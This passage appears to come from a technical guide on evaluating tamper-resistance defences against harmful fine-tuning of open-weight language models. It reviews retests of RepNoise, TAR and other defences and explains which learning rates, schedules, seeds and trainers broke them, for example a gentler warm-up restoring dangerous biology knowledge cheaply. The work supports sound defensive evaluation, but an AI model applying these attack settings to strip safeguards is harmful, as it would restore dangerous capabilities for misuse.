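One way to set the limit is to name an attacker and estimate their budget, but researchers have rarely done so. In an online discussion of RepNoise, a critic noted that one pass through 10,000 examples is very little next to a model's original training. One of the RepNoise developers conceded that the attacks in the paper were tiny and not modelled on any particular attacker. The critic suggested a budget of at least $1 million for hobbyists who want to unlock a popular model and, for a state or a large terrorist group, 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch.

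Published tests fall far short of those figures. The filtered models learned from 550 billion tokens, so 1% of their training is 5.5 billion tokens, or 18 times the longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues. An attack of that length would take about 180,000 steps at their batch size. The gap in money is even wider. Their attack's 17 hours on two processors (34 processor-hours) would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, so $1 million would pay for nearly 10,000 such attacks.

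But $1 million is also more than the model is worth to an attacker. If the original training ran at the same speed as the attack, it took about 61,000 processor-hours, or $184,000 at the same hourly price. An attacker with $1 million could train the model from scratch five times, with the biology data left in.

The cost of training a new model from scratch is therefore the ceiling on an attacker's budget. The RepNoise developer accepted this but thought defences could still be useful at every budget below it. For instance, if governments could one day detect large training runs, a defence that forced attackers to spend nearly that much would also make them detectable.

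The upper limit is lower for a filtered model, because an attacker only has to put the missing data back. The stronger of the two filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. If those documents were of average length, they held about 42 billion tokens, roughly 140 times the longest attack. The attacker would probably need far fewer, since the filter also removed a lot of harmless text. If somebody else has published an equally capable model with no defence, the upper limit drops to the effort of downloading it.

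The evaluator can also base the limit on the undefended control. This means measuring how many steps it takes to make the control harmful, then attacking the defended model for some multiple of that, such as a hundred times as many. The limit then adjusts automatically to the model, the data and the harmfulness score. It shows how much work the defence adds, but not whether the extra work would stop anyone. Rosati and colleagues needed only about 20 steps to restore dangerous biology knowledge to an undefended Llama model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. A hundred times that is 2,000 steps, which a single processor can usually finish in hours.

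The control is a better guide to the minimum length of a test than to the maximum. If evaluators can't test the full budget of the attacker they have in mind, they should still name that attacker and give the fraction of the budget they tested.

### The doubling check

Researchers who study adversarial examples dealt with the same problem years earlier. An adversarial example is an input, typically a photograph, with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The attacker finds those changes in repeated small steps, called iterations, and a defence can appear to work just because the attacker stopped too soon.

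*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, recommends plotting the attack's success rate against the number of iterations. The curve should eventually level off, and the evaluator then doubles the iterations to confirm that the success rate stays the same. Attacks with full access to an image classifier usually levelled off within 100 or 1,000 iterations, although one needed a million. Carlini and colleagues add that few realistic situations would let an attacker run 100 iterations but not 1,000, and that argument applies equally to fine-tuning.

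The check itself works less well for fine-tuning. In a typical image test, each pixel may change only by a set amount, and extra iterations only search more thoroughly within that limit, so the success rate has to level off at some point. Fine-tuning has no such limit on how far the weights can move, so harmfulness may stay level for a thousand steps, while the weights cross a flat stretch of the loss, and then rise.

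Carlini and colleagues also recommend removing the limit on pixel changes. The attack should then succeed every time, and if it doesn't, the evaluator has made a mistake. Fine-tuning attacks already have no equivalent limit, since an attacker with enough data and compute could overwrite every weight. If harmfulness never rises in a test, either the defence withstands this attack at this budget or the attack is faulty. The evaluator should rule out a faulty attack before claiming that the defence withstood it.

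An attack can also pass the doubling check and still be the wrong attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, retested a defended image classifier that reportedly kept 48.4% accuracy under attack. Their attack lowered accuracy to 20% with 50 iterations and 10% with 250, after which more iterations made no difference. Repeating the attack three times on each image lowered accuracy to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, lowered it to 0% after a few repeats. The doubling check had correctly shown that more iterations wouldn't improve the first attack, even though the defence gave no real protection. An evaluator needs a separate budget for repeats and attack variants.

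### Six defences under a longer attack

Zloczower and colleagues applied this check to fine-tuning defences. They built each of six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) into each of four chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B). They attacked the 24 defended models at three peak learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and attacked the four undefended controls in the same way.

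For each run they saved 21 checkpoints, at steps 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10 and so on up to 3,375, with each step number about 1.5 times the previous one. Evenly spaced checkpoints would have been about 170 steps apart and could have missed the entire rise in harmfulness in an undefended model. Each run produces a cost curve, which plots harmfulness and capability against the budget used.

In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the last checkpoint than at release. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same part of training as in the control.

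The count of 72 out of 72 is less decisive than it sounds, because a rise of 0.022 counts the same as a rise of 0.520. A defence that let harmfulness rise only from 0.01 to 0.03 would have done its job. The comparison with the control is stronger evidence. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made practically no difference by the end of the attack, when the six defended models were between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model was at 0.528.

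Some of the other runs are harder to judge because capability also changed. The capability score is the average accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Run | Harmfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | peak of 0.363, then 0.241 at the end | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

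All four rows are from the highest learning rate, but the limit of 0.069 for VAA on Zephyr also held at the other two.

Vaccine failed completely on Llama-2, since the attacked model was both more harmful and more capable than the released one. CTRAP's self-destruction mostly failed, since the attack made the model very harmful while reducing its capability by only about an eighth.

VAA on Qwen3 did leave the attacker with a damaged model, whose final accuracy was no better than guessing on four-option questions. However, harmfulness peaked earlier in the run and then fell by a third. An attacker would keep the best checkpoint, so the last one is the wrong one to report.

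VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception. It held at every checkpoint, but it lowered the model's capability score at release to 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary Zephyr. A developer would be unlikely to publish a model with that much damage. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that the attack was limited to three passes through 9,000 examples, so they can't say whether VAA would survive a longer one.

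The researchers also note that every run used the same seed, one harmful dataset and one training objective, so the 72 runs are much less varied than a reader might assume from their number. The three learning rates are different attacks, so they can't stand in for repeats. The experiment varied how long the attacker trained but not how many distinct examples the attacker had. The researchers chose the settings for four of the defences using the same capability questions on which they later reported results.

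The researchers also implemented the defences themselves. For example, they adapted SAM-unlearning, a method for erasing biology knowledge, to make models refuse harmful requests, and its original developers might have got better results from it. Better tuning probably wouldn't have changed the outcome on Llama-3.1, where all six defences failed almost completely, but it might matter where results are closer.

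Scoring adds a lot of work to an experiment like this. The complete set, including four extra undefended models, came to 96 runs and 2,016 checkpoints. The models answered 1,000 harmful prompts at each checkpoint, which produced about two million answers to score. An evaluator who can't score this many should reduce the number of prompts or checkpoints before shortening the attack.

### Checkpoints and finished runs

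Because of the learning rate schedule, a checkpoint at step 100 of a long run isn't the model that an attacker would get from a 100-step attack. In the runs by Zloczower and colleagues, the first 100 steps fell within the 337-step warm-up and averaged about 15% of the peak learning rate. Their rates add up to about 15 times the peak, compared with 100 times if the rate had stayed at its peak. The checkpoint at step 1 is the released model, because the learning rate for that step was zero.

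An attacker who planned for 100 steps would fit the whole learning-rate schedule into those 100 steps. The table gives the summed learning rate, as a multiple of the peak, for a checkpoint of the long run and for finished runs of the same length. The middle column assumes the same schedule shape, with a warm-up over the first tenth of the run and then a cosine decay to zero.

| Steps | Checkpoint of the 3,375-step run | Finished run, same shape | Finished run, constant rate |
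|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| 337 | 168 | 168 | 337 |
| 1,125 | 914 | 562 | 1,125 |
| 3,375 | 1,687 | 1,687 | 3,375 |

Checkpoints from before step 337 understate what a short attack could do. The long run needs about 184 steps to reach the summed learning rate of a finished 100-step run, and 260 steps to match 100 steps at a constant rate. This makes an early break point (the smallest budget at which harmfulness crosses a stated threshold) look larger than it is. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that their early checkpoints don't show the least training an attacker would need.

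After step 337 the checkpoint has the larger sum, but either attack could turn out more harmful, because the checkpoint's learning rate is still high and models often improve as the rate falls.

A second problem is that the decay flattens the end of the curve whether or not the attack could still make progress. Between the last two checkpoints, at steps 2,292 and 3,375, the run used 32% of its steps but only about 6% of its summed learning rate, so the curve is almost guaranteed to be level there.

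The doubling check therefore needs a new run with its schedule stretched over twice as many steps. For VAA on Zephyr, that would be a run of 6,750 steps. Comparing the middle of the original run with its end doesn't work, because the number of steps doubles between step 1,688 and step 3,375 but the summed learning rate grows by only 28%.

Separate runs are cheaper than they sound. If the longest run takes $T$ steps, finished runs at half that length, a quarter, an eighth and so on take

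$$\frac{T}{2} + \frac{T}{4} + \frac{T}{8} + \dots < T$$

steps altogether, so a full set of finished attacks costs less than twice as much training as the longest one alone. Evaluators can save even more by using the checkpoints to find roughly where harmfulness starts to rise and adding finished runs only around there.

### Defences trained on longer simulated attacks

Several defences simulate an attack during safety training, and a developer might hope to increase resistance by simulating a longer one. The simulations have been short. The version of TAR in the original paper simulates 64 steps, but Hossain and colleagues point out that the version of TAR in the code for T-Vaccine, another defence, simulates only one, so results reported for "TAR" can come from two quite different defences.

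The obstacle is cost. If the developer simulates 300 steps of attack for every step of defence, 15,000 steps of defence need 4.5 million steps of attack. Wen and colleagues get around this with a method called Patcher. They fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful data for $T_{\text{train}}$ steps and record the total change in the weights, $\delta$. They then train the original model for 1,000 steps to minimise

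$$\alpha\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on safe answers and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The first term rewards the model for staying safe after somebody adds the attack's changes to its weights. The developers repeat the cycle 15 times, so the whole procedure simulates 4,500 attack steps and takes 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

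They also offer a theoretical reason for simulating longer attacks. Ideally, the developer would follow the gradient of the safe loss after the real attack, which lasts $T_{\text{test}}$ steps. The simulation gives an approximate gradient, and for small learning rates its relative error $\sigma$ satisfies, to a close approximation,

$$\sigma \le \eta\, T_{\text{test}}\, M_{\text{harm}} + \eta\, k\, G\, M_{\text{safe}}$$

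Here $k = T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}}$ is the number of steps that the simulation leaves out, $M_{\text{harm}}$ and $M_{\text{safe}}$ are the smoothness constants of the harmful and safe losses, and $G$ limits how large the harmful gradient can be relative to the safe one. A longer simulation shrinks only the second term, which vanishes when the simulated attack is as long as the real one. The first term grows with $\eta T_{\text{test}}$, the summed learning rate of the real attack, which the attacker controls. The result also assumes that the attacker uses plain gradient descent with the developer's data and learning rate.

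In the experiments, Patcher gave little protection with 50 simulated steps and improved quickly up to 300, after which the gains tailed off. Wen and colleagues suggest that a long simulated attack drifts from the path of the real one because the two use different data. They used 300 simulated steps to defend a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, then attacked it for 2,000 steps. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the attacked model complied fully 18.2% of the time, against 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. On two other sets, the figures were 18.1% against 38.8%, and 26.5% against 58.6%.

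Patcher withstood 2,000 steps of a real attack, almost seven times the 300 steps in its simulated attack, but the real attack included only about a third more harmful examples. Only a fifth of its data was harmful, and the rest was school mathematics. At four examples per step, the model processed about 1,600 harmful examples in the real attack and 1,200 in the simulated one, which used only harmful data. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the step counts alone would suggest against the view that a defence fails once the attack is longer than the simulated one.

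Patcher also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew and when the learning rate rose from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. With LoRA at the higher rate, more than 60% of the answers were fully harmful. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this as a vulnerability. In a separate test, they kept the dataset size fixed and varied the number of steps in the real attack. Patcher stayed ahead of the other defences as the steps increased.

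None of this establishes that a longer simulation moves the break point. The experiment with 50 to 300 simulated steps compared success rates after one fixed attack, so a lower rate could mean the break point had moved a long way or hardly at all. The comparison with TAR is also inconclusive. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training, with a 91.2% attack success rate on AdvBench, but Wen and colleagues had limited it to 250 rounds of training to match the compute used by the other methods, so the poor result may be unrelated to its 64-step simulation.

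Researchers who protect image generators use a similar design. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) describes a defence that simulates an attack of only three to five steps, but starts from weights that already include the changes from a longer attack, which the developers rerun once per pass through the data. Leaving out those changes gives an otherwise identical defence that accounts for only the short attack. Comparing these two versions is also the right way to settle the question in language models. An evaluator would train several versions that differ only in the length of the simulated attack, attack each with purely harmful data until it breaks, and see whether the break point grows in proportion to that length, more slowly, or not at all.

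## Choosing learning rates and schedules

Once evaluators have set a budget, they need to find the learning rate that does the most damage within it. An attacker can try any rate without using more compute per run, so a test at a badly chosen rate underestimates the damage an attacker could do with a better one. Nobody knows the most damaging rate in advance, and a defence can change it, so evaluators have to search for it with a sweep, a set of attack runs at different rates.

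### Setting the range

The rates in a sweep should differ by a constant factor. Doubling the rate roughly halves the steps an attack needs, whatever the starting rate, so going from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ has about the same effect as going from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. A factor of about three is a reasonable start for full fine-tuning with AdamW. The five rates 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ cover a hundredfold range. A factor of ten needs fewer runs but can miss a narrow range of rates that work. After the first round, the evaluator can add rates on either side of the best one.

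The range is wide enough when the lowest rate is too slow and the highest is too fast. A rate is too slow if the model ends the run clearly less harmful than it does at a better rate, and too fast if the loss shoots up without recovering or the model loses its ordinary abilities. The evaluator should check both ends of the range on the undefended control and on the defended model, because a defence can shift both limits. The evaluator should then train both models at every rate in the combined range, including rates that ruin one of them. If the defended model doesn't become harmful at any rate, the evaluator can still use its training loss to check whether it was learning anything in the slowest run.

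Defences that remove knowledge need a different control. The ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct already answers about 71% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, so fine-tuning it on biology can't show whether an attack can restore lost knowledge. A better control is a model that has been through ordinary unlearning but has no protection against fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2025), which introduced TAR, tested such a model by leaving out the second of TAR's two stages. The model scored 27% before the attacks and 62% on average after them, so the attacks could restore knowledge.

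### The edge check

If the strongest attack in a sweep used the lowest or highest learning rate tested, a stronger one may lie just outside the range. The evaluator should extend the range in that direction until attacks get weaker on both sides of the best rate.

The TAR results show why. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 attacks on their biology model, mostly at learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵, with two at 2 × 10⁻⁶. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions after 500 steps with AdamW on the same biology data, averaged over three seeds. Numbers in brackets are for RMU, an ordinary unlearning method.

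| Attack | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no warm-up | 60 (66) | 25 (65) | 25 (57) |
| Full fine-tuning, 30-step warm-up | 61 (67) | 25 (62) | 25 (60) |
| Full fine-tuning, cosine decay with restarts | not tested | 53 (65) | 52 (64) |
| LoRA, no warm-up | not tested | 68 (70) | 62 (69) |

In the top two rows, TAR kept the model at random guessing at the two higher rates but lost most of its effect at the lowest. An even lower rate might have restored more knowledge. RMU also did slightly worse against the lowest rate than against the others, so the sweep never reached a rate that was too low for either model. It did get close to the upper limit, since the attack on RMU was weaker at 4 × 10⁻⁵. In the LoRA row, the strongest attack was again at the lowest rate tested. The attack on TAR went from succeeding to failing somewhere in the untested tenfold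 gap between 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁵.

The summed learning rate would have been a poor guide to which runs broke TAR. The full fine-tuning runs that broke it had a sum of about 0.001, a tenth of the sum in the runs at 2 × 10⁻⁵ that failed to break it. Moving the weights more didn't help, so the runs at the higher rate must have failed for some other reason.

A low learning rate doesn't break every TAR model, though. The version that restricts chemistry knowledge stayed between 27% and 30% at 2 × 10⁻⁶, while RMU rose to 51%. LoRA at 2 × 10⁻⁵, among the strongest attacks on that version, reached only 38%.

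The edge check works only if at least one attack succeeded. If every run fails, no learning rate stands out, and the evaluator has to rely on the other test of the range, which is whether the lowest rate was too slow and the highest did damage. Uniformly low scores over a narrow range of rates are very weak evidence that a defence works.

### A new sweep for each budget and training method

The best learning rate depends on how long the attacker trains. *Representation Noising* trained an undefended Llama-2 model on harmful examples and scored its harmfulness from 0 to 1. With 1,000 examples, the model scored 0.47 at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.74 at 8 × 10⁻⁵. With 10,000 examples, it scored about 0.73 at every rate tested. An evaluator who tuned the rate on the longer attack could have chosen 3 × 10⁻⁵ and then badly underestimated how harmful the model becomes after the shorter one.

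So each budget on the curve needs its own choice of rate. If each budget is half the one before, testing five rates at every budget takes less compute than ten of the longest runs. If that is still too much compute, the evaluator can run the full sweep at only the smallest and largest budgets, then test the other budgets using only rates between the best ones from those two sweeps. This could miss a defence that behaves unusually at intermediate budgets.

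LoRA needs its own sweep too. Its learning rate applies to the small added matrices, so the same value has a different effect than in full fine-tuning, and people usually choose a higher one. A defence may also resist one method but not the other, as TAR did at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

The same goes for optimisers. LLMU, another ordinary unlearning method, scored 30% on the biology questions before any attack. Tamirisa and colleagues raised this to 63% using AdamW at both 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵, but got only 27% and 30% using plain gradient descent with momentum at the same two rates. LLMU has no special protection against gradient descent with momentum, so the rates were probably too low for that optimiser. TAR's scores of 24% and 25% against the same two momentum attacks are therefore hard to count in its favour.

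### The RepNoise tests

The developers of RepNoise wanted to remove the information that an attacker's training would build on. Their defence minimises

$$L_{\text{harmless}} - \beta L_{\text{harmful}} + \alpha L_{\text{noise}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the added terms. $L_{\text{harmless}}$ keeps the model good at ordinary text. The minus sign in front of $L_{\text{harmful}}$ makes it worse at producing harmful answers. $L_{\text{noise}}$ pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise at every layer. The developers added this term because a model can become bad at writing harmful answers while its internal activations still carry everything needed to write them. Depth seems to matter. When they left the earliest ten or so layers unchanged, an attack at 3 × 10⁻⁵ with 1,000 examples raised harmfulness to 0.73, and the defence was useless.

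The main test used a Llama-2 7B chat model, harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, and a classifier that scored harmfulness from 0 to 1. Each attack made one pass through the data at four examples per step, so 1,000 examples took 250 steps and 10,000 took 2,500. All three models in the table scored 0.05 before the attack.

| Learning rate | Examples | Undefended | Security Vectors | RepNoise |
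|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.12 |

RepNoise looks excellent here, and its scores barely change across the learning rates tested, but the highest rate is only 2.7 times the lowest. In a sweep where each rate is three times the last, all these rates would fit between two neighbouring runs. The undefended model's results show that the lowest rate was a bit slow for the shorter attack. Its score hardly fell at the highest rate, so the table gives no sign that the tests had reached the upper limit.

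*Representation Noising* states that higher learning rates and more data can defeat RepNoise, as can a thorough search over attack settings, and that nobody should treat it as a comprehensive defence.

Qi and colleagues found that RepNoise could fail without higher learning rates. They repeated the developers' attacks on the released RepNoise model with the same code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the examples. The original code used a fixed order, so every repeat gave the same result. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different seeds, and the original scores fell within the range of their results. But at learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the attacked undefended model.

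In the retest, the defence failed at learning rates that the developers had already tested. The original table had one run per setting, and the defence happened to hold in every one. A sweep with single runs can't distinguish a learning rate at which the attack never works from one at which it works one time in five, so the sweep needs repeated runs at each rate.

Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the test questions had appeared in the data used to train and attack the defence. They built a new attack set of 4,986 examples and a non-overlapping test set of 699 questions. Using their own training code, they found no significant difference between the RepNoise model and the undefended one.

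### The TAR tests

TAR has two stages. In the first, the developers train the model to map dangerous text to fixed random activations, while keeping its performance on other text. This removes the knowledge on paper, but ordinary fine-tuning brings it back. In the second stage, they simulate attacks and choose weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

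where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over several such attacks. For knowledge restriction, $L_{\text{TR}}$ rewards a model that is still as uncertain as possible about the next word of a dangerous text after the attack. $L_{\text{retain}}$ protects ordinary performance, and the $\lambda$ factors set the balance between the two.

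Tamirisa and colleagues chose uncertainty as the target after they tried maximising the attacker's loss, as an earlier method had done. The model learned to make the loss rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the later steps stayed easy. Rewarding uncertainty kept the loss high throughout all 64 simulated steps.

They also built versions that simulated 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and attacked each for 1,000 steps. The longer the simulation, the longer the attacker's loss stayed high. This is the best evidence so far that longer simulations delay the break point, and it comes close to the comparison that Patcher's developers didn't run. But the experiment covers only one attack set-up, and it measures the attacker's loss, which doesn't show how much dangerous knowledge came back or when.

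Every simulated attack on the biology model used full fine-tuning with no warm-up, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 4 × 10⁻⁵. In the table above, TAR held at 25% under those conditions. It did much worse against LoRA, a lower learning rate and a schedule with decay, none of which the developers had simulated. But its protection carried over to a 30-step warm-up and to attacks almost eight times as long as the simulated ones.

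Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks from the original TAR paper on an updated model from the TAR developers. Each attack ran for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the attacks differed only in batch size and whether they used a 30-step warm-up. The original paper had reported accuracy near random guessing for two of them and about 45% for the third. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five seeds, the best run of each exceeded 60%, and the original results fell within the range of the new ones.

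The developers accepted this finding and traced part of the cause to a standard software component, which had replaced their chosen seed with its own default. As a result, the test attacks presented the data in orders already used in TAR's training. After fixing the fault, the developers confirmed that results at 1,000 steps vary with the order of the data, but reported that the defence held consistently for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks. The revised tests stop at 500 steps.

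### What happened in the first steps

TAR did make some attacks less reliable. To find out how, Qi and colleagues plotted the loss during the attacks and found a sharp spike in the first few steps, along with very large gradients. They suspected that these gradients caused large, unintended weight changes that broke the model before it could learn anything.

If the defence depended on a rough start, a gentler start should weaken it. To test this, Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up from 30 steps to 100 and then let the learning rate decay along a cosine curve. They kept the data, peak learning rate, batch size and number of steps the same. The spike mostly disappeared, the loss fell smoothly, and the attack restored most of the model's accuracy every time. The modified attack took no more computation than the original, and its learning rate, summed over all steps, was about 0.01, half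 that of a run at a constant rate.

The experiment shows convincingly that the defence depended on the schedule. The explanation is less certain, because AdamW divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so no weight can move by much more than the learning rate in any of the first ten steps, however large the gradient becomes. It seems more likely that moving nearly every weight by the full learning rate at once was enough to push the model into a region of far higher loss.

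AdamW could then have made the damage last, because its running average of squared gradients decays slowly. If the gradient on the first step is 100 times as large as on later steps, then with standard settings the updates are still only about a tenth of their normal size after 100 steps, and a quarter after 500. The attack would look stalled for hundreds of steps without the defence doing anything more. No one has tested whether this happened with TAR, but an evaluator could check by restarting the optimiser partway through the run.

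It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the warm-up, since Qi and colleagues changed the decay at the same time. Tamirisa and colleagues' results suggest that decay matters. Their 30-step warm-up made no difference at 2 × 10⁻⁵, but a schedule that repeatedly decays and jumps back to its peak, and that has no warm-up in its standard form, raised accuracy from 25% to 53%. LoRA may have succeeded for a related reason. The correction it adds usually starts at zero, so the first steps barely change the model.

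Evaluators should treat the schedule as a separate setting and run the learning-rate sweep at least twice, once with a constant rate and once with a long warm-up followed by decay. Each schedule needs its own sweep because a warm-up can make higher peak rates usable. It also helps to record the loss and the size of the gradient at each of the first hundred steps. If either spikes, it's worth trying a gentler start before concluding that the defence works.

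Results with the gentler schedule also cast doubt on whether TAR had removed any knowledge. Qi and colleagues used this schedule to fine-tune the model only on the biology text that TAR's developers had wanted it to remember. Accuracy on the dangerous questions largely recovered, although that text shouldn't have taught the model the answers. Tamirisa and colleagues had fine-tuned on the same kind of text for 500 steps at a constant rate and measured 24% accuracy. Similarly, training a RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behaviour. In both cases, the information was probably still in the model.

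### The effect of the training software

A trainer is the program that runs fine-tuning. It orders the examples, computes the loss, and applies the optimiser and the schedule. Two trainers can run different attacks even when an evaluator gives them the same settings.

Qi and colleagues repeated their attacks with a widely used Hugging Face trainer, and the attacks became more consistent and generally stronger. The model defended with RepNoise ended up as vulnerable as the undefended one. Attacks on TAR with a constant learning rate, which had sometimes failed when run with the TAR developers' code, succeeded more reliably.

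One difference for RepNoise is that the original code computed the loss on every token, including the question and the padding (filler that makes all the examples in a batch equally long), so the attack was partly training the model to predict filler. The new code counted only the harmful answers. Qi and colleagues also had the model sample among likely words when answering the test questions, instead of always taking the most likely one. Their comparison therefore can't show how much of the increase in harmfulness came from the trainer itself.

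Scoring software can have the same effect. An earlier release of the TAR biology model appeared to perform at chance on WMDP, but it scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. The developers found that the data they used to preserve ordinary abilities accidentally included dangerous material, and the updated model no longer had this problem.

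An evaluator should use a well-tested trainer, confirm that it makes the control harmful, and publish the code and settings. Running the defender's own code once is also worthwhile. If the two give different results, the evaluator should judge the defence by the stronger attack, and comparing the two may reveal what the defence depends on.

### When a learning-rate limit is legitimate

RepNoise and TAR both came with stated limits, so an evaluator who runs a broader retest and breaks them outside those limits hasn't refuted the original claims. The debate should be about which limits a developer may set.

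An evaluation can reasonably limit the learning rate if somebody can enforce that limit. A company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers can choose the rate itself or refuse any rate above a maximum. Its evaluator can ignore higher rates but should test everything customers may do below the maximum, including every permitted schedule and number of passes through the data. If customers can fine-tune a model that they have already fine-tuned, the evaluator should also test repeated jobs, because each one starts a new schedule.

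For example, Security Vectors, from the RepNoise table, adds a component that has to stay in place during training, so it only works if the defender runs the fine-tuning. It held at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and mostly failed at 8 × 10⁻⁵. A company that capped the rate at 3 × 10⁻⁵ could reasonably rely on the first result, at least for attacks like those in the test.

Nobody can enforce a limit on the learning rate once the weights are released. The threat model in *Representation Noising* doesn't include one, and the range of rates appears only in the experiments. A limit on compute is different, because an attacker may really have only so much. Tamirisa and colleagues set a compute limit and give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example.

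A developer releasing weights can make an honest claim about a range of learning rates in two ways. The first is to show that rates outside the range don't work on this model because they are too slow for the budget or destroy the model's abilities. The limit is then an experimental result that other people can check. The second is to make only an average-case claim, covering the rates that ordinary users choose. Qi and colleagues consider protection against accidental removal worthwhile progress, provided that developers clearly say they are claiming nothing more.

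Defenders can also argue that making attacks harder is useful even if some succeed. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can eventually get around tamper-resistance, but say that it raises the initial cost. How much it does so depends on the attacker. Qi and colleagues estimate that their 1,000-step attack with the gentler schedule, on the text that TAR's developers wanted the model to forget, took about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations. At the speed and price assumed earlier for the attack on the filtered models, that would cost about $7, so five seeds would cost about $35 and a sweep of twenty runs about $140. These sums wouldn't deter a serious attacker. The skill needed to diagnose a failed run may be a bigger obstacle, but only until somebody publishes settings that work.

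Developers can also repair a weakness after a test exposes it. An early version of TAR failed against attacks that switched between harmless and dangerous data partway through, which raised accuracy to 58.7% on average. After the developers added such an attack to the simulations, accuracy fell to 29.7%. They could probably add attacks that use LoRA or a gentler schedule too. Anyone testing the repaired model should include schedules and learning rates that the developers didn't simulate, since a real attacker would try those next.

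## Repeating runs and searching for the strongest attack

The same attack, with the same learning rate and schedule, can succeed on one run and fail on the next. An evaluator therefore has to decide how many runs to do and how to combine their results.

### Why the mean misleads

In an MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) attacked TAR with full fine-tuning and with methods that train few parameters. TAR resisted better than models without safeguards, but the same attack succeeded from some initialisations (the random starting points of runs) and failed from others. LoRA, for example, starts some of its added matrices with random values. Qi and colleagues saw similar inconsistency when they retested RepNoise and TAR with five seeds. Tamirisa and colleagues claim that attackers can't remove TAR's safeguards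 even after hundreds of steps, which could be true of most runs but false in the worst case.

Suppose five runs of an attack end with harmfulness scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.20 and 0.70. The mean of 0.25 makes the defence look mostly effective, but an attacker can simply keep the model that scored 0.70. Adding the standard deviation, also 0.25, doesn't help much, because it doesn't show that four runs failed and one succeeded. For a worst-case claim, the evaluator should report the highest score and the number of runs it took to find it, and preferably every score.

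The mean does suit an average-case claim about people who fine-tune for innocent reasons. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two undefended models on harmless instructions, five times each with different seeds. The largest difference between seeds was in a small Llama model, which after four epochs complied with 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another.

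Part of that gap may come from scoring. The models sampled their answers at random, and when Fraser and colleagues scored one fine-tuned model five times, they got five different results. With their 440 prompts, random sampling adds a standard deviation of at most 0.02. An evaluator can remove this noise by always taking the model's most likely next word, or reduce it by averaging several scorings of the same model. Averaging over scorings is fine for a worst-case claim because it measures one model more precisely, whereas averaging over seeds mixes models the attacker would keep with models they would discard.

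### How many runs are enough

If each run succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If an attack has a 20% chance of working on each run, an evaluator who does five runs has a 33% chance of never seeing it work.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the success rate when every run fails. The usual 95% limit is the success rate at which $n$ runs would all fail only 5% of the time. It equals $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$ once $n$ is above about ten.

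| Independent runs | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 20% | Highest true rate consistent with no successes (95% limit) |
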